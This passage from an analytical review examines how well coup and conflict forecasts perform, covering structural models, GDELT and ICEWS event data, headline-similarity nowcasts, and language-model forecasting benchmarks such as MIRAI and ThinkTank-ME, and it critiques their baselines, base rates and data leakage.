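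The combined model correctly predicted two of the eight changes and raised 25 false alarms. Its accuracy was 99.2 per cent, slightly below the 99.8 per cent from always predicting no change. Beger and colleagues call this the accuracy paradox and recommend other measures. They also show how the results over the full 13 years vary with the alarm threshold.

| Alarm threshold | Changes caught (of 44) | False alarms | Warnings that were right |
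|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43% monthly risk | 22 | 2,199 | 1% |
| 1.6% monthly risk | 4 | 77 | 5% |

About half of the 77 false alarms at the higher threshold came within six months of a real change. Counting those as correct raises the share of correct alarms to 52 per cent. This figure is generous because it includes the years used to train the model. Beger and colleagues also do not specify that the alarm had to come before the change, so an alarm set off by the turmoil after a coup may count as correct.

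Crystal Cube's developers report a higher AUC than this model on the same 23 months. But the two systems also use different structural data and methods, so the result does not show that GDELT is better than ICEWS for this purpose. The result also depends on about the same handful of events.

### Coup forecasts without event records

The yearly forecasts from Predictive Heuristics use no news data. The 2017 version covers 161 countries and averages the results of a Lasso regression and a random forest. Its inputs include national income, infant mortality, type of government, the leader's years in power and past coups. Trained on data up to 2006 and tested on 2007 to 2016, the model had an AUC of 0.806 for coup attempts.

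The area under its precision–recall curve was 0.052. This measure is roughly the average precision across all thresholds, and a random ranking scores about the base rate. The 2020 version used random forests and more political data. It scored almost the same in a test on 2010 to 2019, with an AUC of 0.810 and a precision–recall area of 0.047, about four times the base rate of 1.2 per cent. The models therefore tend to rank countries with coup attempts near the top of the list, but most of the countries they flag have no coup. The 2010 to 2019 test included only 18 country-years with an attempt.

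Event data could help to fill a gap in structural data. About 30 per cent of the coup attempts since 1960 dropped out of the 2017 dataset, mostly because the World Bank had no figures for the country. Many of the missing cases were in newly independent states, where coups were common. GDELT needs only news coverage to produce a record, though its coverage of such countries is also thin. Another argument for event data is that they change quickly. In LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, graduate students who studied 150 countries over four decades found that sudden political or economic change was a better guide to coups than a country's long-term conditions alone.

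*Predicting Regime Change* describes CoupCast as a system that estimates each month the chance that a coup will overthrow each national leader, using likely causes taken from academic research. Curtis Bell developed it at the non-profit One Earth Future. According to CoupCast's page, its public estimates end in August 2021, the project moved to the University of Central Florida that December, and the team planned to relaunch it in spring 2025. The page gives no accuracy scores, so CoupCast provides no evidence on whether monthly data improve on yearly data.

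### Finding coups by the meaning of headlines

*Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text* (Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues, 2026), by a group in Barcelona, uses news text directly instead of event records. It covers coups, illegal extensions of leaders' terms and attacks on the courts in more than 170 countries. A language model turns each headline into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers compare this list with those for a few example headlines, such as "Military seizes power", and combine the similarity scores for each country and month.

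GDELT's coding scheme has no category for a coup, so GDELT would probably record the headline "Soldiers detain president after unrest" as an arrest. A text classifier can avoid this weakness. In an illustration in *Forecasting and Nowcasting with Text as Data* (Vassallo, 2026), a classifier gives the same headline an 87 per cent probability of describing a coup.

The group uses the scores in a "nowcast" that flags countries that may have just had a coup or another disruption. People check these cases before adding them to the list of events. Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* reports that the nowcast finds events more precisely than a list of keywords does. The group also uses the scores in a separate model that forecasts whether a disruption will occur in the next 12 months. This model combines the text with the country's past events, political ratings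 and economic data.

Vassallo reports an AUC of 0.72 to 0.77 for coups, depending on the training data and which cases the test includes, and an average precision of 0.10 or 0.11. If three to six of about 170 countries have a coup attempt each year, that precision is roughly three to six times the base rate. However, the model makes a new 12-month forecast every month, so one coup can count as up to 12 successes. Vassallo plots text-only forecasts beside those from the full model for Mali and Belarus, but gives no separate scores for the text-only forecasts. Vassallo breaks down only one forecast by input, and its inputs include national income and the history of disruptions as well as the headline scores.

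| Forecast | Target | News data | Base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Cube | Irregular change, next month | GDELT | 0.52% | 0.774 |
| ICEWS models, combined | Irregular change, next month | ICEWS | 0.21% | 0.839 |
| Yearly forecast, 2017 version | Coup attempt, next year | None | Under 4% | 0.806 |
| Yearly forecast, 2020 version | Coup attempt, next year | None | 1.2% | 0.810 |
| Barcelona model | Coup, next 12 months | Headlines | Not given | 0.72–0.77 |

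The forecasts without news data rank countries about as well as those with it. This doesn't prove that news is useless, because the forecasts differ in their targets, periods and windows, and monthly forecasts are harder. Measuring what GDELT adds would require comparing a structural model with and without GDELT's records, on the same list of coups and the same months, which none of these studies did.

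### Thailand and the difference between detection and forecasting

Qiao and colleagues' GDELT series for Thailand counts mentions of protests, not coups, but two of its ten highest peaks coincide with the coups of September 2006 and May 2014. These peaks probably occur because people demonstrate against a coup and because reports about it describe the protests that came before. They show that GDELT's protest counts rise sharply once journalists are writing about a coup.

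The series is a seven-day average that includes the three days after each date, so coverage of a coup raises the values for the days before it. A rise just before a coup is therefore not evidence of a warning. Suppose that protest coverage stays at its normal level of 1 through the day before a coup, then jumps to 15 for a week. The smoothed series would read 3, 5 and 7 on the three days before the coup, which would look like building tension even though coverage had not yet changed.

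Even if both peaks had come a week early, a rule that forecast a coup at each of the ten highest peaks would have been wrong eight times, including once because of a protest about an Irish rugby team.

Thailand in 2014 was also the best-known success for forecasts made by other means. Beger and colleagues delivered their report on 8 May, with probabilities for April to September based on data up to March. Thailand was fifth on their list, at 6 per cent. The army seized power on 22 May, and the group wrote on its blog, Predictive Heuristics, the same day, "We predicted this event last month". The post puts Thailand fourth, perhaps from an earlier version of the list. Jay Ulfelder ranked Thailand tenth in a separate set of coup forecasts.

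Fifth out of 168 countries is a good ranking, but Thailand's probability of an irregular change was only 6 per cent. The probabilities for the top 20 countries add up to about 1.2, which amounts to a forecast of roughly one change somewhere among them. The forecast also covered irregular changes of any kind, not just coups. The day before the report was due, Thailand's constitutional court removed Yingluck Shinawatra as prime minister, and Beger and colleagues wrote that this would itself count as an irregular change. By their definition, the forecast event had happened two weeks before the coup.

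The model detected a publicly reported political crisis. Protests had been growing since late 2013, and the opposition was demanding Yingluck's resignation. Such a crisis can last for months and end in an election, a compromise or a coup. News data can show that the crisis exists, but its outcome may depend on a few officers who have good reason to keep their plans secret.

Capozza's *When Coups Win* models that choice. The plotters wait, then act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution. This would explain why roughly half of all attempts succeed (206 of the 414 on Powell and Thyne's list). It also suggests why the date is so hard to forecast. The government reads the same newspapers as the forecaster, so a plot that showed up clearly in the news would probably lead to arrests instead of a coup. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 281 conspiracies alongside 880 successful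 and failed coups between 1945 and early 2026, but nobody knows how many other plots never became public.

The ICEWS models give some support to the idea that protesters seek publicity and plotters avoid it. In the internal-conflict model, more protests against the government were associated with an earlier change of leader, but recorded tension within the government had no clear effect. This evidence is not decisive, because the model also includes a term that combines the two.

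Some coups follow public warning signs. The Thai army declared martial law on 20 May 2014 but denied that this was a coup, then took power two days later. GDELT has a code for martial law, so a daily model could in principle have reacted. Vassallo also finds that, on average, headlines begin to resemble coup headlines shortly before coups take place. The usefulness of these signals depends on how often they appear without a coup following, which can't be measured from an average taken only around known coups. A researcher would need to collect every declaration of martial law, or every rise in the similarity scores, and count how many were followed by a coup within a week or a month.

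## Language models that forecast from event records

Researchers who forecast with language models usually write each event record as a link between an actor and a target, with a date and an event type. If Kenyan teachers demonstrate against their government on 6 March 2026, the teachers are the actor and the government is the target. The researchers hide one of the four parts and ask the model to fill it in from earlier records.

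| Hidden part | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (6 March 2026, KENEDU, 141, ?) | KENGOV, the government of Kenya |
| Event type | (6 March 2026, KENEDU, ?, KENGOV) | 141, demonstrate or rally |

The earlier records might show that the teachers demanded a pay rise in February, the government refused, and the teachers threatened to march. A demonstration would then be a sensible answer to the second question.

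Neither question tests whether a model can predict that a protest will happen. The first states that teachers will demonstrate on 6 March. If teachers demonstrate on 20 days a year and target the government on 18 of them, a model that always answers "the government" is right 90 per cent of the time, even if it cannot predict which days they will demonstrate. The second question is closer to a forecast, but it still reveals that something will happen between the teachers and the government that day. To forecast protests this way, a researcher would have to ask about every day, including days with no record, and accept "nothing" as an answer.

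Deng, de Rijke and Ning (2024), in *Advances in Human Event Modeling*, draw a similar distinction. They say that filling in links is usually a ranking problem, in which a model orders the possible answers from most to least likely, while a forecast of unrest gives a yes or no for a place and period.

### From graph networks to language models

Some researchers forecast unrest with graph neural networks, which learn about each actor from its links to others. Deng and colleagues warn that these networks may do poorly in regions with little training data. A language model has already been trained on text about many actors before it receives any event records, though it may also generate false statements about them.

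Researchers first used language models for single steps of a forecast. In a system called LAMP, an ordinary event model predicts possible next events, and a language model generates possible causes for each one. The system then searches past records for events that resemble those causes, and another network ranks the predictions by how well the retrieved events support them. Later systems use a language model for the whole forecast.

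### MIRAI

*MIRAI* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which a language model searches GDELT's records and news articles, then predicts which types of event will occur between two countries on a given date. It includes only events between countries, so the Kenyan march would not appear. Its only protests are those by people in one country against another, such as Jordanians demonstrating against Israel.

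The database has 991,759 GDELT records from January to November 2023, which reduce to 59,161 distinct combinations of date, countries and event type. The 705 test questions come from November events with at least 100 mentions that day and five downloadable articles. Each question has an average of three correct event types.

The model repeatedly chooses what information to look up, writes a line of code to search the database and reads the result, until it is ready to answer. In one example, it had to predict how Australia would act towards China on 18 November. It read that Australia's leader had visited China and that the two countries had agreed to ease tensions, so it predicted diplomatic cooperation. GDELT instead recorded disapproval and accusations, as it had for much of the preceding period.

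The main experiment used GPT-3.5, and the researchers ran it five times with different sources of information.

| Information available | F1, root codes | F1, three-digit codes |
|---|---|---|
| None, immediate answer | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| None, step-by-step reasoning | 26.7% | 10.5% |
| News articles only | 21.8% | 5.4% |
| Event records only | 41.4% | 26.9% |
| Records and articles | 44.2% | 29.6% |

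Event records helped a great deal, but adding articles to them raised the root-code score by only 2.8 points, less than the variation between runs. On a smaller set of 100 questions, GPT-4o scored 45.5 per cent and GPT-3.5 38.2 per cent.

The main comparison lacks a persistence baseline, which would predict the same event types recorded between two countries over the past few days. That baseline would have been right about Australia and China. It would probably also do well on material conflict, one of the two classes in which the language models scored highest. Ye and colleagues attribute that high score to long-running conflicts between the same countries. The scores also fell as the lead time grew from one day to 90. The model may therefore have gained most of its advantage by looking up what usually happens between two countries, which doesn't require a language model.

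### ThinkTank-ME

In *ThinkTank-ME*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) hid the target of each event instead of its type. They replaced GDELT with POLECAT because they considered CAMEO too dated for current politics. Their data cover 35 countries and territories, 17 of them in the Middle East.

The system consists of many copies of Llama 3.1, a fairly small language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each copy on one country's events to make it an "expert", then tried several ways of combining the experts' answers. Suppose one expert answers "Israel" with a confidence of 0.5 and two answer "Lebanon" with 0.3 each. Taking the most confident answer gives Israel, while adding up the confidence in each answer gives Lebanon, with 0.6. The best version used a separate model to choose the most suitable experts for each question, then added up their confidence in each answer.

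| Method | Correct targets |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 without extra training | 15.5% |
| One expert chosen for each question | 18.6% |
| One model trained on all countries | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o without extra training | 23.5% |
| All experts, confidence added up | 23.9% |
| Selected experts, confidence added up | 24.6% |

The gain probably comes from combining several answers rather than from expertise in particular countries, because a single chosen specialist did worse than the one model trained on everything. Li and colleagues instead credit collaboration between specialists. They could test this by training several copies of the general model and combining their answers by vote. The final system leads GPT-4o by only 1.1 points, and GPT-4o scored higher in four of the eight countries with separate scores: Israel, Egypt, Iraq and Qatar.

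Accuracy in Yemen was 51.6 per cent, about twice the overall figure. The most likely reason is that events there repeatedly involve the same few parties. A baseline that always predicts each actor's most frequent past target would show how much of the accuracy comes from this repetition, but none was included.

### Forecasts for 22 conflict zones

Nemkova tested in 22 countries whether language models forecast worse where press attention is low, measuring attention by the number of GDELT articles per ACLED event. The models had to say whether deaths from armed conflict over the next 30 days would exceed 130 per cent of their recent level. In one version of the test they received only the country's name and the dates, and in a second they also received the number of ACLED events in each of three earlier months.

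The test covered the latest 30 months for each country, or 660 cases. For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression on earlier months. Its inputs included the number of recent deaths and whether that number was rising, but not the country. The persistence rule predicted an escalation if deaths had risen by more than 30 per cent between the last two fortnights.

The table covers the seven countries with at most two articles per event, such as Myanmar and South Sudan, and the 11 with between two and ten, such as Sudan and Ukraine. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the study's precision and recall.

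| Method | F1, least covered | Balanced accuracy, least covered | F1, middle group | Balanced accuracy, middle group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.40 | 50% | 0.37 | 50% |
| Persistence | 0.36 | 56% | 0.27 | 54% |
| Logistic regression | 0.40 | 56% | 0.41 | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.39 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 44% | 0.36 | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 with event counts | 0.34 | 54% | 0.21 | 47% |
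| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.17 | 46% | 0.16 | 45% |

In the least-covered countries, Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 cases, so its forecasts could not distinguish dangerous months from ordinary ones. GPT-4o did worse than a coin toss. In the four most-covered countries (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o never predicted an escalation, though five occurred. The regression predicted all five but also raised 17 false alarms.

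Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and attributes this to uneven coverage in their training data. The first claim is well supported, but the second is weaker because Llama also predicted an escalation every month in six better-covered countries, including Ukraine and Israel. Israel had the most articles per event of any country. Llama's constant predictions of escalation seem to match a country's reputation for violence more closely than its press coverage.

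The comparison with the regression is also unfair to the language models, because the regression had the latest death counts. A model given only "South Sudan, March 2025" has no information about whether violence rose in February, and can do little more than estimate how dangerous the country generally is. Even the event counts in the second version ended before the month that the regression used, and they didn't include deaths.

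In the least-covered countries, the event counts lowered F1 but slightly raised balanced accuracy for both models. Nemkova finds that the counts made forecasts worse there, but this holds only for F1, which favours models that constantly predict escalation when a quarter of cases are escalations. In the middle group, the counts made forecasts worse on both measures. The regression's balanced accuracy was 56 per cent in the least-covered countries, which suggests that there are no good forecasts for them, with or without a language model.

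### How a test can flatter a language model

A language model's training data may include the outcome it is asked to forecast. If the data run to December 2023, a question about November 2023 tests recall as well as forecasting. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how testing models on such questions, along with small samples, led several early studies to overestimate them. Search results can also reveal outcomes. For example, a search for articles published before 1 March may return one that its editors updated on 5 March.

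MIRAI matched event dates to publication dates and hid later material from the model. Its test month was November 2023. The training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o ends before then, in September 2021 and October 2023, but GPT-4 Turbo's runs to December 2023, so that model may have seen reports of the test events. It still scored lower than GPT-4o, so any such exposure did not help it much. Li and colleagues took Llama 3.1's training cutoff of December 2023 into account when they chose their test events.

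Nemkova did not separate the test months before the models' training cutoffs from those after. The 30 test months run from September 2023 to February 2026, so if Llama 3.3 has the same cutoff as Llama 3.1, at most four of them could have been in either model's training data. Leakage is therefore a minor concern in that study, and the models did badly despite any that occurred.

These safeguards stop working as companies release new models. Current models have all trained on news from well after November 2023, so MIRAI's original questions are no longer a fair test of them. Lee and colleagues recommend benchmarks that keep adding questions whose outcomes nobody yet knows.

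Errors in the records can also raise a model's score. Suppose a newspaper reports the Kenyan march again on 7 March without giving its date, and GDELT records a second demonstration on that day. A model that copies the previous day's record will be marked correct, although no one marched on 7 March. A model can also learn the software's recurring errors. If GDELT regularly codes a "war of words" between two governments as fighting, a model that predicts "fight" will be marked correct.

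MIRAI's minimum of 100 mentions only partly protects against false records, because Hoffmann and colleagues found many of them even among GDELT's most widely reported protests. The minimum also removes most events in little-reported places from the test. Li and colleagues removed duplicates and checked the names of actors. Nemkova's forecasts are the least exposed to false records, because Nemkova takes the ground truth from ACLED and uses GDELT only to measure attention.

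### Are coded records still needed?

MIRAI contains the most direct comparison of coded records with raw text. A model scored 41.4 per cent with records alone and 21.8 per cent with articles alone. The gap greatly overstates the value of the records, because the correct answers are themselves GDELT codes. A model that searches the records retrieves past answers in the right format, while a model that reads articles has to predict how GDELT's software would code them.

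GPT-3.5 also scored lower with the articles than without any information, which suggests that they distracted it. One of the search functions returned only headlines, and GPT-4o was right more often when it then opened the full articles. Today's models can read far more text than GPT-3.5 and make better use of it. Nobody has repeated the comparison with a current model and a ground truth independent of GDELT, so the result is weak evidence about which source would be better now.

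In *From newswire to nexus*, Croicu and von der Maase (2025) argue for forecasting from text because hand-coded datasets reduce each report to a few fields, such as place, date and number of deaths, and appear weeks after the event. They trained language models to forecast directly from news agency reports whether fighting between two armed parties would escalate or ease, and report that these models did better than models based on past violence. They still needed UCDP's coded records for training, because its coders had linked reports to the parties and deaths they described. They also studied only the 25 pairs of parties with the most coverage, so their results may not hold for conflicts with less coverage.

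Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, gave GPT-4 and Llama 2 a summary of recent news, GDELT's average tone and Goldstein score, and 12 weeks of deaths from ACLED. With this information, GPT-4's average error in forecasting monthly deaths fell from 176 to 97 in Iran but rose from 326 to 363 in Somalia.

The largest improvement was in Israel, but that result is unreliable. GPT-4's scores there with the added information match Llama 2's scores without it to the last decimal place, so the researchers probably copied one set into the wrong table. The study also can't show what GDELT contributed, since the models received all the added information at once and ACLED's data on deaths was the most obviously useful part.

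Coded records are still useful for counting events, however well a language model reads the news. A forecaster who wants to know how often protests have followed fuel price rises over 20 years needs a consistent list of both, and a language model could produce that list only by coding the articles itself. Some researchers already use language models to code articles, so forecasters may soon be choosing between old and new coding software.

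The other use of GDELT's records is to find articles for a language model to read. GDELT collected about 530,000 articles a day in early 2023, according to El Ouadi and Beskow, far more than anyone would pay to have a model read for each forecast. The records can narrow the search to, for example, threats of protest in Kenya this week, and the model can then read those articles and discard the false records. Nemkova and colleagues used GDELT this way to find the articles they summarised. False records do less damage here than in a count of events, but the search still misses events that GDELT did not record.

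### What forecasting tournaments leave open

Language models that search the news now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on general questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

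These tournaments use a different kind of question from a weekly protest forecast. In the spring round, Metaculus, the organiser, asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares. The round's subjects ranged from elections to sport and space. People wrote the questions, so someone had to notice each issue beforehand, and each question needed a public source that would settle the answer. Both conditions favour well-reported events. A bot that reads the news has much less to read in a country as thinly covered as Myanmar, where many small protests may have no article.

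ForecastBench, another contest, generates some of its questions automatically from ACLED, economic data, share prices and Wikipedia. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on these data-based questions in May 2026. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The institute also notes that these questions suit language models because answering them involves looking up data and working out base rates.

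That result suggests that a language model with access to past ACLED counts could forecast future ones well. But the published ranking combines the ACLED questions with questions on share prices and other topics, and it doesn't separate countries with extensive news coverage from those with little. Scoring the ACLED questions by country, against a persistence forecast, would show whether the bots' skill extends to places that journalists rarely visit.
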